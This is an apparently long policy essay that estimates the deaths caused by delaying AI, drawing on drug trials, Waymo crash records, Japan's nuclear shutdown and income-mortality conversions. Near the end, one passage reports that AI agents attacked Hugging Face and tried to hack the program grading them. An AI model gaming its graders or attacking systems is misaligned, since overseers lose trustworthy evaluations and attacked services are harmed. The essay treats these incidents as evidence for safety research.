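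In his CEPA article, Williamson mentions Google DeepMind's hope of cutting the average time to discover a drug from five years to two. Trials and review take another seven and a half years, so the total would fall from 12.5 years to 9.5, or by about a quarter. Even instant discovery would cut it by only 40%. Williamson argues that AI drugs need no safety rules of their own, because clinical trials apply however a drug was discovered. That is a sound argument against extra rules, but it also means that rules on AI don't affect most of the wait for a new drug.

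Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so investigators need thousands of patients to confirm that it works. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug twice as effective needs only about a quarter as many. He points to the Covid vaccines, which regulators authorised in nine months and, in his view, could have authorised in about two. If a good drug can be authorised in a year and companies test hundreds at once, he thinks trials are compatible with a transformation of medicine within a decade.

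The vaccines are a favourable example, though, because so many people were catching Covid that investigators could soon see whether a vaccine prevented it. A pill that prevents Alzheimer's disease might work perfectly and still need years of follow-up, because the people taking it would not have become ill for years anyway. Amodei recognises the same problem for drugs against ageing. He hopes scientists will find early signs in the body that reliably predict later illness, so trials can measure those instead.

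Amodei also no longer relies on good drugs moving quickly through the present system. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warns that without reform AI will "jam or overload" drug regulation. He wants agencies to prepare standards for accepting AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests, and for comparing patients with simulated control groups so that trials need fewer volunteers. He also wants faster approval for treatments that work unexpectedly well.

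In his 2024 essay, he was less worried about the last step, claiming that medicines generally reach patients once they exist. The blood-pressure drugs that doctors and patients underused for more than a decade are a clear exception, even though they were cheap pills for a common condition.

### How many deaths a frontier delay adds if trials are the limit

If every treatment spends a fixed eight years in trials, a one-year delay in discovery still makes every treatment a year late. The formula's estimate therefore remains 28 million deaths, but they occur eight years later than they would without trials.

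The number of deaths attributed to delaying AI falls only if trial capacity is limited. Suppose hospitals and regulators can test 100 drugs a year and AI invents 300 a year. After three years, they have tested 300 AI drugs, and 600 more are waiting. If AI had arrived a year later, they would have tested 100 ordinary drugs in the first year and 200 AI drugs over the next two. They test 300 drugs either way, so patients lose only the difference in benefit between 100 AI drugs and 100 ordinary ones. That difference could be large if the AI drugs are much better, but it is smaller than a whole year's medical progress.

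So the formula must also include the share of a delay in frontier AI that reaches patients. The table shows the case of a one-year delay and a tenfold speed-up in research.

| Share of the delay passed on to patients | Lives lost if AI would avert half of deaths | Lives lost if AI would avert a tenth | Break-even risk reduction if AI would avert half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (trials take a fixed time) | 28 million | 5.6 million | 0.34 points |
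| Half | 14 million | 2.8 million | 0.17 points |
| A tenth (a long queue for trials) | 2.8 million | 560,000 | 0.034 points |

No AI-discovered drug has been approved yet, so the share of a delay in discovery that reaches patients cannot be measured from past cases. Amodei's warning about an overloaded system implies that this share would be well below one if nothing changed. His reforms would raise it, because without a queue every delay in discovery would delay treatment by the same amount. Reforming drug approval would therefore save lives, but it would also increase the number of deaths caused by each further year of AI delay.

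For people mainly concerned about the invisible graveyard, drug approval may be a better target than AI regulation. Cutting a year from the drug pipeline would bring every new drug forward by a year, including those developed without AI, and would not change the probability of catastrophe. Amodei similarly wants the government to test frontier models and block dangerous ones, as it does with aircraft, but in medicine and other fields that AI speeds up, he worries more about regulators causing delay than about them missing risks.

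Bostrom instead uses the bottleneck to argue that any wait before launching superintelligence should be fairly short. He thinks that systems just short of general human ability are unlikely to cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need extensive trials and then more time to reach enough of the world, so people would go on dying at about the present rate during the wait. But superintelligence would presumably have to test its medicines on people too, at least at first. Most deaths would then continue for some years after a launch, and an earlier launch would have saved the people who died in those years only if it had come early enough.

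### Keeping medical AI while slowing general AI

Safety advocates reply that society could slow the general AI systems that might escape human control without slowing specialised medical AI.

The record so far supports those who argue that medical AI could advance during a pause on frontier models. Such a pause would not have stopped the mammography software, AlphaFold or Insilico's system, because all three are specialised. The mammography software only reads mammograms. AlphaFold, which won its creators a Nobel Prize, predicts the shapes of proteins, and Insilico built its system to find drugs.

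But this record is biased towards older and narrower tools. Any drug that has reached a late-stage trial by 2026 was started years ago, when general models were of little use in a laboratory. If today's frontier models are finding better drugs, there will be proof around 2030.

Proponents of the argument reply that the largest gains need general systems. Amodei calls AlphaFold a proof of principle from "a narrow tool in a narrow domain". The discoveries he thinks matter most, such as CRISPR, came from someone noticing that a fact from one field solved a problem in another. An AI that could do this would have to read widely, form its own hypotheses, design experiments and direct a laboratory for weeks. It would closely resemble the systems that safety advocates want to slow down, so a rule could not easily exempt it as a medical tool.

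The reply is strong only if narrow tools can deliver most of the benefit of general AI. Suppose again that general AI would avert half of all deaths. If narrow tools alone could avert a tenth of all deaths just as soon, a one-year delay to general AI would result in about 22 million extra deaths instead of 28 million. If they could avert four-tenths, the delay would result in under 6 million. The mammography and drug results are too modest to establish that narrow tools can deliver most of the benefit.

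Bostrom warns that specialised systems could spread the ability to make new and more lethal biological weapons. A program that designs useful viruses is an obvious example of such a system. An exemption for all medical AI would therefore cover some of the tools that biosecurity experts worry about most.

Even so, Bostrom accepts that specialised AI could strengthen the case for waiting. If it produced effective treatments for ageing, fewer people would die during a delay, and the best time to launch superintelligence could be considerably later. He finds this more plausible if general AI is still several decades away, much longer than Amodei or the AI Futures Project expects without a deliberate slowdown.

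## Driverless cars and nuclear power: delay with countable deaths

The medical benefits of faster AI are mostly forecasts. Driverless cars and nuclear power stations already exist, so researchers can use crash records and death statistics to estimate how many people die when caution keeps them out of use. Japan's nuclear shutdown has probably killed more people than the accident that prompted it. Most of the deaths that delaying driverless cars could cause are still in the future.

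### RAND's case for releasing imperfect cars

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked how safe driverless cars should be before people may buy them. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compares a lenient rule, which allows sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver, with strict rules that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. They simulated American road deaths under hundreds of different assumptions about the future. In the long run, the strict rules never saved more lives than the lenient one. They sometimes saved about as many, but in the worst case they led to more than half a million additional deaths.

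RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In the first, driverless cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of all miles driven by 2060, saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. More people want one from the start, so the cars reach 80% of miles in 30 years instead of 40, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. The twenty-year wait results in 520,000 more deaths, an average of 26,000 for each year of delay.

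This result depends heavily on how the cars learn. Their software improves by encountering new situations on the road, so a large fleet of mediocre cars should improve faster than a small test fleet. Strict rules did as well as the lenient one only if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible. Their simulation could not test that judgement. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model does not predict how fast driverless cars will spread or improve, but calculates deaths from the user's guesses about both.

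Kalra and Groves did not conclude that the most lenient rule was best. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes their view that a middle ground might save the most lives, because people tolerate fewer mistakes from machines than from other people. Kalra warned that a backlash against a single crash could halt the whole industry, and that this might cost more lives than anything else. (Her husband was then president of a company developing driverless vehicles, which RAND disclosed, adding that he had no influence on the work.)

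### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

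| Crashes with any injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Hitting a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Rear-end crashes have fallen least, probably because a robotaxi can do little to avoid being hit from behind. The table counts every crash, whoever was at fault.

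Waymo built its human baseline from police crash records and official mileage figures for passenger cars in the same areas, excluding freeways. It raised the number of human injury crashes to account for the 32% that are not reported to police. It also gave more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, which tend to be denser and more dangerous.

These choices make a large difference. For San Francisco, Waymo's baseline for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) puts the human rate at 1.27, because it uses police-reported crashes across the whole urban area without either adjustment. Waymo's rate there, 0.67, is about half even this lower figure.

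Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, handled unreported crashes differently. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal government, so the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless cars and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That rate was 68% lower than human drivers' rate, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The reduction in all reportable crashes varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and there was none in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

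In 31 of the 64 crashes the Waymo was empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that set off an airbag have also fallen by 82%. The mix of crash types in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) fits Waymo's especially large reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes, although it does not measure how often the cars crash overall. None of this evidence covers Waymo's rivals, which do not publish enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

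The average human driver is also a modest standard. Goodall (2021) observes that the average includes drunk and distracted people, so a car that crashes at the average rate is safer than a drunk driver but less safe than a sober one. The average is still a reasonable comparison for estimating the deaths caused by delay, as long as robotaxis replace a typical mix of drivers.

### What the record cannot yet show about deaths

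Fatal crashes are rare even among human drivers. In the IIHS data, they were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one every 45 million miles, so Waymo's record of none in its first 50 million miles was unremarkable. At the human rate, 271 million miles would produce about six, and Waymo says it has still not driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. Kalra and Paddock had calculated in *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating the reliability of driverless cars could take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. If a regulator demanded proof about deaths before release, no test fleet could provide it.

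Driverless cars have since been in fatal crashes. NBC Bay Area reported the first in early 2025. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes another, in which a vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo.

Waymo has also tried to estimate the effect on deaths by simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This supports the idea that fewer injuries will mean fewer deaths, but Waymo was testing its own product. The road data also leave out freeways and snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

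### The cost of a year's delay

The number of lives lost to a year without driverless cars is roughly

*lives lost* = *yearly road deaths* × *share of miles they would have driven* × *reduction in deaths per mile.*

The table uses 37,000 American road deaths a year, RAND's figure for 2016. It assumes that the miles driverless cars take over would otherwise be as deadly as the average mile, which overstates the deaths prevented if the cars mostly replace slow city driving.

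| Share of US miles | Lives lost if deaths per mile fall by half | Lives lost if they fall by 80% |
|---|---|---|
| One in 16,000 (Waymo in mid-2026) | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 1,900 | 3,000 |
| 80% | 15,000 | 24,000 |

The top row is based on Waymo's recent growth. Its taxis had driven more than 220 million miles by the end of March (Waymo, 2026), so they drove about 50 million in the next three months, a rate of 200 million a year. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year.

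Taking every Waymo off the road for a year would therefore lead to about two more deaths that year. The toll would be large only if the pause also delayed all later growth by a year, which could bring it to 24,000 deaths over several decades. RAND's example gives a similar figure, 26,000 a year, although it assumes growing traffic and faster adoption after a late launch.

Cheap robotaxis could also increase traffic, which would offset some of the reduction in deaths. But if they had 80% fewer deaths per mile, they would have to drive five times as many miles as the cars they replaced to offset all of it.

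### Why driverless cars are still rare

In RAND's example, Americans could buy a driverless car in 2020. Federal regulation does not seem to be the main reason almost nobody rides in one today. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) explain that the federal vehicle safety standards do not address automated driving systems, so the software can be released without any agency's approval, unlike drugs, which need approval from the FDA.

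States have more control, but their permission has often come before the cars were ready. RAND reported in 2017 that California might allow cars without a human driver on its roads from June 2018. Waymo's driverless miles in San Francisco began in 2022. State permits may explain part of that gap, but Waymo also had to make the cars work, and they carry expensive sensors. The company still chooses to expand in stages. In February 2026 it started service in Dallas and Houston for riders on a waiting list, and in August it opened to everyone. It had yet to test its cars without a driver on Dallas freeways.

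Some of the remaining faults are serious. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining reports that Waymo cars in Austin passed school buses that had stopped for children. In one incident, a remote assistant in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt from the car, and the car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed that bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

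Accidents have probably delayed the industry more than any standing rule. Teoh and colleagues name two that shut down whole programmes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Uber sold its self-driving division two years later. In 2023 a car from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company stopped its driverless service that October. Regulators caused that delay, but only after the kind of accident Kalra had warned about, and more caution beforehand might have kept Cruise on the road.

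Political resistance could matter more as the cars spread. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that Jackie Fielder, a San Francisco supervisor, wants residents to be able to vote on whether driverless cars may operate in their communities, after Waymos killed animals in the city. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, applies the graveyard argument to roads when he complains that people expect the cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting a human driving record" that includes tens of thousands of deaths.

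Waymo's progress also weakens the RAND study's premise, from Kalra and Groves, that driverless cars were unlikely to improve rapidly without widespread use. At least in a few cities, Waymo's cars achieved an injury rate about 80% below the human one after fewer miles than Americans drive in an hour. A rule requiring cars to be 75% safer would have delayed them there by much less than twenty years. The rule might still cause a long delay for cars that people can buy and drive anywhere, which are much harder to build.

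### Japan's nuclear shutdown

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in March 2011, Japan's other nuclear stations also stopped operating, and utilities burned fossil fuels instead. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) found that electricity became more expensive, so people used less of it, including for heating, and more of them died in very cold weather.

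In a brief for the Cato Institute, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) compared these deaths with those from the accident. They could attribute no deaths directly to radiation, though projections suggest it will eventually kill 130 people. The evacuation caused an estimated 1,232 deaths. If their results hold for the whole country, the higher prices probably killed more people within four years than the accident did, or more than about 340 a year. Most of the accident's deaths were also due to a precaution, since the evacuation killed about nine times as many people as radiation is likely to. Without the evacuation, however, radiation might have killed more people.

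World Nuclear News' *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds* presents this comparison as a verdict on the shutdown, but closing the other reactors could only prevent future accidents. If another accident would have killed about as many people as Fukushima, the shutdown had to prevent roughly one every four years to save as many people as it killed. Japan had run commercial reactors since the 1960s with only one accident on that scale, so the shutdown almost certainly did not prevent that many. It might still have saved as many people as it killed if the next accident could have been many times worse, for example by contaminating Tokyo.

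The price study leaves out deaths from fossil fuel air pollution. In a working paper, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2019) estimated that this pollution killed about 1,100 additional people a year after Germany closed roughly half of its nuclear capacity and coal filled much of the gap. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) applied typical death rates from coal and gas to all the nuclear electricity the world produced between 1971 and 2009, and estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths. That figure assumes that fossil fuels would otherwise have supplied all of the electricity, which is plausible for most of the period but harder to defend now that wind and solar power are cheap.

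### How a temporary restriction can last

Critics of precaution also cite nuclear power as evidence that temporary restrictions become lasting ones. Japan never passed a permanent ban after the Fukushima accident, but its reactors had to meet new safety standards and win local support before restarting. The first did so in 2015. Fifteen years after the accident, most of the 54 reactors Japan had in 2011 had still not restarted. Neidell and colleagues note that the higher electricity prices outlasted the period they studied.

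The incentives that critics see in drug regulation would produce this result, especially since keeping a reactor closed requires no new decision. The industry also loses trained staff and suppliers while reactors are closed, so restarting them becomes harder each year.

The incentives are only part of the explanation. Some of Japan's reactors were old, and their owners scrapped them rather than pay for upgrades. Many voters also wanted the reactors to stay closed. Even a small chance that a restriction will last for decades can account for most of its expected harm. A one-year shutdown with a 10% chance of lasting thirty years has an expected length of almost four years. Similar reasoning leads some people to fear that an AI pause would become permanent.

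### Known benefits and bounded harm

Both technologies have measurable benefits and a limit on the harm they can do. A faulty robotaxi endangers the people near it, and its maker can correct the software or park the fleet. Fukushima was one of the worst nuclear accidents in history, yet it caused at most a few thousand deaths. Because the harm is limited, a regulator can allow the technology if it saves more people than it kills, and learn from the accidents that follow.

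These examples also rely on hindsight. People remember driverless cars and nuclear power as cases of too much caution because both turned out to be safer than many had feared. In 2017 nobody knew how safe Waymo's cars would be, and an Uber test car killed someone the following year. A fair test of precaution would also include technologies adopted too quickly, such as thalidomide.

Frontier AI has neither feature, so driverless cars and nuclear power are no better as analogies for it than drug approval is. RAND's argument that early use leads to faster improvement applies to AI's ordinary faults, but not to a system that people could no longer switch off.

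The difference in scale also matters when a single rule affects both kinds of AI. Suppose a pause on frontier AI also delayed American driverless cars by a year, and all 24,000 lives in the table were lost as a result. The pause would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by 0.0003 percentage points. A rule that delayed only driverless cars would have to save 24,000 lives on the roads to offset the same loss. Legislators can therefore consistently favour deploying robotaxis quickly and slowing frontier AI.

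## Lost economic growth and its conversion into lives

Many of the deaths caused by Japan's nuclear shutdown happened because electricity had become too expensive. Anything that makes people poorer can similarly cause some of them to die earlier, because they have less to spend on heating, food, safer cars and medical care. If slowing AI also slows economic growth, it could cause deaths this way even if AI never discovers a drug.

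The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who used the slogan "richer is safer" in 1981, is usually credited with the idea. *Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2017) reviews later attempts to estimate how much lost income leads to one death. The first formal model, built by the decision scientist Ralph Keeney in 1990, implied one additional death for every $8–19 million lost (in 2015 dollars), depending on who bore the loss.

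In 1992 the White House budget office used a similar figure, one death per $7.5 million in costs, against a proposal to limit air contaminants in workplaces. *On the Relevance of Risk-Risk Analysis to Policy Evaluation* (Arnold 1995) reports that the limits would have prevented 8 to 13 deaths a year at a cost of $163 million. By the office's figure, that cost would have caused about 22 deaths. The office suspended its review of the rule, and Congress called two of the office's analysts to testify. The congressional auditor objected that nobody had shown that lower income causes the deaths associated with it.

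*Health Transfers* (Kuchler, Teague and colleagues, 1999) applied the method to a possible ban on harvesting oysters in the Gulf of Mexico from April to October. The ban would prevent about 17 deaths a year from contaminated oysters, but Broughel and Viscusi report that the lost income would cause 8 to 12 deaths. The paper also explains why it matters who loses the money. A rich person has already paid to remove the large risks that are cheap to remove, while a poor person who loses the same sum may have to accept one of them.

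### How economists derive the figure

The direct method compares people's incomes with their death rates. American studies using this method estimate that each $8 million to $26 million of lost income causes one death. The main objection is that the correlation overstates the effect of income. Sick people earn less, so part of the correlation reflects the effect of health on income. Education also improves both health and income, and one of the studies that Broughel and Viscusi review found that most of the effect of income disappears after controlling for education.

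Windfalls provide a better test, because health doesn't affect who wins a lottery. The results are mixed. A 2016 study of Swedish lottery winners found no evidence that wealth affected adult mortality, although an earlier Swedish study had found that winners were less likely to die. Americans who received larger pensions through a quirk in the law died at higher rates than slightly younger people who did not. But in American counties where a Native American casino opened, deaths fell by 2% after four or more years.

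Broughel and Viscusi reply that most studies that find no effect follow adults for only a few years, while poverty probably does the most harm in childhood. That is plausible, but it also means many of the deaths would come decades after the loss and would be very hard to attribute to it.

They accept that the direct estimates are probably too low, and prefer to calculate the figure from two other quantities:

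*income loss per death* = *value of a statistical life* ÷ *share of each extra dollar that people spend on health.*

Policymakers use the value of a statistical life to price a small reduction in many people's risk of death. *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* illustrates it with 10,000 people who each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. If each would pay $900 to remove the risk, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death.

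Broughel and Viscusi used a figure of $9.4 million for the cut in health spending that leads to one death, and estimated that Americans spend 8 to 12 cents of each extra dollar on health. Together, these figures imply one death for roughly every $75–123 million of lost income. Their update, *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (2021), raised the range to $83–134 million, with a midpoint of $108.5 million. At the midpoint, a company's $10 million compliance programme would cause about a tenth of a death.

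This method assumes that the last dollars people spend on health buy as much safety as they would be willing to pay for. If insured patients spend much of that money on care that does little for them, losing it would cause fewer deaths than the method estimates. But people also buy safety through better housing and cars, and counting that spending would lower the estimated loss of income that leads to one death.

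If every $100 million or so in costs leads to one death, few rules cause more deaths than they prevent. Nine American air pollution rules that Broughel and Viscusi examined had average costs of $24 million or less per life saved, although the number of lives saved was very uncertain. Portney and Stavins (1994), in *Regulatory Review of Environmental Policy*, similarly concluded that the health effects of compliance costs are unlikely to be significant in most cases. The argument is more relevant to AI if a rule slows growth across the whole economy.

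### What free-market institutes have estimated

Free-market institutes argue that AI regulation is costly, but their main papers do not estimate the cost. Levine's June 2025 Cato Institute paper on state and local rules sorts state laws into those that commission studies, those that punish harmful AI-generated content and those that regulate AI models. He reasons that broad rules on models have the largest opportunity cost because they affect the most uses.

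He reports that state legislators introduced more than 600 AI bills in 2024, of which fewer than 100 became law. For the potential gain, he cites a forecast from Goldman Sachs and other financial institutions that AI could raise world GDP by 2 to 10% within a few years. He calls this forecast "incredibly bullish".

As evidence that regulation reduces such gains, Levine compares the United States with Europe. The seven largest American technology firms are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU, and in 2023 American startups attracted 165% more venture capital. The gaps are real, but he infers that European regulation is a key cause without separating its effects from those of other differences between the two economies. The venture capital figure also predates the EU's AI Act. He does not estimate how much growth any American bill would prevent.

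Broughel's *Rules for Robots*, a report for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, comes closer to counting lives. He recommends comparing the risks that an AI rule reduces with its "health opportunity costs", meaning the risks people face because the rule makes them poorer, but he does not apply his own conversion figure to any AI rule. He also argues that wealth helps a society cope with many kinds of danger, which is true of floods and epidemics but not of a catastrophe that nobody survives.

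The result of such a calculation can depend on how many years it covers. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, analysed an American workplace safety rule and included the investments that companies would forgo to pay for it. On that basis, the rule starts to increase the risk of death after 69 years, and after a century it has caused 2,134 more deaths than it has prevented. A similar calculation for an AI rule would depend on guesses about the economy of the 2090s.

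### Forecasts of growth with AI

Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on growth range from barely noticeable to unprecedented. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises many of them. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, because most of the tasks it can affect have low value or are hard to automate reliably. A 2025 forecast using the Wharton Budget Model predicts that AI will raise American GDP by a total of 1.5% by 2035. The OECD estimated in the same year that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it.

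Much higher forecasts assume that AI will automate research as well as production, so that growth leads to faster growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a scenario based on former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade.

Karger and colleagues also surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in most official and private forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, the economists gave on average a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work by 2030. Even in that scenario, their median growth forecast was 3.5%. They expected businesses to adopt AI slowly, and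 pointed out that power plants and data centres take years to build.

The experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues were very uncertain about the rapid scenario, with an 80% range for growth in 2050 of 1 to 7%. They disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive, so the rapid progress of AI since the survey closed has not resolved most of the disagreement.

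### A one-year delay in numbers

Suppose that a rule delays AI's contribution to growth by a year. The economy misses one year of extra growth, and stays smaller than it would have been for as long as AI keeps adding to growth. The income lost each year is roughly

*income lost* = *size of the economy* × *extra growth from AI.*

The table assumes a $25 trillion economy, about the size of the American one in 2019 prices, that would grow by 2.07% a year without AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* uses that baseline and translates Acemoglu's estimate into 0.12 percentage points of extra growth. The last column uses $20 million per death, which is within the range of the direct estimates.

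| Growth with AI | Income lost per year | Deaths per year at $108.5 million each | Deaths per year at $20 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.19% (Acemoglu) | $30 billion | 280 | 1,500 |
| 3.5% (economists' rapid scenario) | $360 billion | 3,300 | 18,000 |
| 30% (Aschenbrenner) | $7 trillion | 64,000 | 350,000 |

The highest estimate of deaths is more than a thousand times the lowest, for the same delay in the same country. Most of the difference comes from the growth forecasts.

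The 30% row is the least reliable, because economists estimated the income loss per death from much smaller changes in income. In an economy growing by 30% a year, people who had to wait a year for that growth would still soon be far richer than people are today, and extra money saves fewer lives as people get richer. The table also leaves out poor countries, where a much smaller loss of income can cause a death.

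The deaths in the 3.5% row are few compared with those that delays in finding cures might cause. About 3 million Americans die each year. If AI would speed up medical research tenfold and eventually avert half of all deaths, a one-year delay would cause about 1.4 million American deaths. At 3,300 deaths a year, it would take more than four centuries for lost income to cause as many. Lost growth therefore matters most to the graveyard argument if AI does little for medicine.

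### Pricing lives in money

Regulators usually make the opposite conversion, from lives to money. They multiply the number of deaths a rule would prevent by the value of a statistical life and compare the result with the rule's cost. The Regulatory Review's *Failing to Think Properly About the Value of a Statistical Life* (2020) explains that this method replaced an older "cost of death" measure, which counted lost earnings and medical bills and greatly understated what people would pay to reduce their risks.

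The two conversions are easy to confuse. Dividing the $30 billion in the table by the $9 million value of a statistical life gives about 3,300, which is the number of deaths people would pay $30 billion to prevent. The loss itself would cause about 280 deaths. Treating lost GDP divided by the value of a statistical life as a death toll therefore overstates the deaths about twelvefold.

Adding the deaths caused by lost income to the lost income itself would count the same money twice. Arnold explains that people who lose income give up some consumption, leisure and medical care, which together are worth the income lost. In the example, 280 deaths at $9 million each come to $2.5 billion, which is the part of the $30 billion that people would have spent on their health.

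Broughel and Viscusi nevertheless suggest including these deaths when calculating a rule's net benefits in money. By Arnold's reasoning, that is legitimate only for harm that the people who lose the income do not take into account, such as medical bills that others pay. Otherwise, one has to count either lives on both sides or money on both sides.

*Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* (Milford 2026) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency appears to be abandoning decades of work on pricing the health benefits of cleaner air, arguing that the figures suggested more precision than the science supports. But leaving out uncertain benefits amounts to valuing them at zero. Officials would make the same mistake with AI if they counted the growth that a rule prevents but ignored the reduction in catastrophe risk because nobody can measure it.

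### Who receives the growth, and what an accident would cost

Growth saves lives only if the money reaches people whose health depends on it. The economists in the survey expected the richest tenth of American households to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050 in the rapid scenario. They also expected AI to eliminate about 10 million jobs, and losing a job can damage a person's health. Broughel and Viscusi cite a study which found that the loss needed to cause one death is about twice as large among the richest fifth of Americans as among the poorest fifth. If most of AI's gains go to the rich, delaying those gains would cause fewer deaths than the table suggests.

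Public spending may matter more than growth. When several American states extended Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, each life saved cost $327,000 to $867,000 in 2007 dollars. Even after inflation, that is at most about a hundredth of $108.5 million. A government that taxed away 1% of AI's extra income and spent it equally well could save about as many lives as the table attributes to all of that income. Supporters of faster AI can fairly answer that growth makes such programmes easier to afford, but a legislature could also expand them during a delay.

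An AI disaster would also reduce growth. By the same conversion, an attack that did $300 billion of damage, within the range Amodei fears, would lead to about 2,800 deaths through lost income alone. Its damage would equal ten years of the losses in the table's lowest row, but less than one year of those in the middle row. In the survey, some economists listed war, social collapse and extinction among the ways rapid AI progress could reduce GDP. The bottom of the survey's range for the rapid scenario, 1% a year, is below the growth economists could expect without AI.

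## Whether delay makes AI safer

A delay saves lives in expectation only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than the break-even amount. Delay lowers the risk if people use the time to learn how to control AI systems, but it can raise the risk if computing power accumulates in the meantime or a careless developer takes the lead. The case that researchers could use extra time well is much stronger in 2026 than in 2023, though nobody has measured how much a year of work would lower the risk.

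### How opinion moved

Even people who feared extinction from AI used to dismiss slowing it down. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people around her would spend over a decade trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet thought it delusional to ask the world not to build a dangerous one. She had collected objections to a slowdown, including that it would let less careful people get ahead, that fast progress might be smoother and so safer, and that alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their developers intend) is most useful just before dangerous AI arrives. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, dates the change in attitude to about 2023, when the public began to grasp the implications of ChatGPT and a global pause started to look achievable.

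In 2023, Amodei thought a pause was pointless because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He changed his mind in 2026, after AI research accelerated and agents attacked Hugging Face. He now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, also tried to hack the program that graded them, and some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, behavior that researchers could not have studied in GPT-4.

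His reasoning also counters an argument Barnett made in 2023. Barnett was sceptical of a long pause partly because the arguments for catastrophe seemed to him abstract and remote from the behaviour of real systems. GPT-4 appeared to him to grasp most of human morality, and he saw no strong reason to expect an AI's motives to go wrong in new situations if its other abilities carried over well. The 2026 incidents are evidence about real systems and count against Barnett's optimism, though they don't show that a more capable AI would kill everyone.

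### What a year of work might be worth

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) estimated how much delay would reduce the risk from AI. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that alignment researchers would need about fifty years to bring that chance close to zero. If progress were steady, each year of work would lower the chance by about one percentage point.

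He set this against the dangers that people face while they wait. Launching superintelligence is a "step risk", which people run once. Asteroids and nuclear war are "state risks", which add up for as long as people remain exposed to them, and a well-behaved superintelligence might remove them. With the ordinary deaths from the break-even calculation added, a one-year delay breaks even when

*fall in catastrophe probability* = (1 − *p*) × (0.75 points × *s* + *q*).

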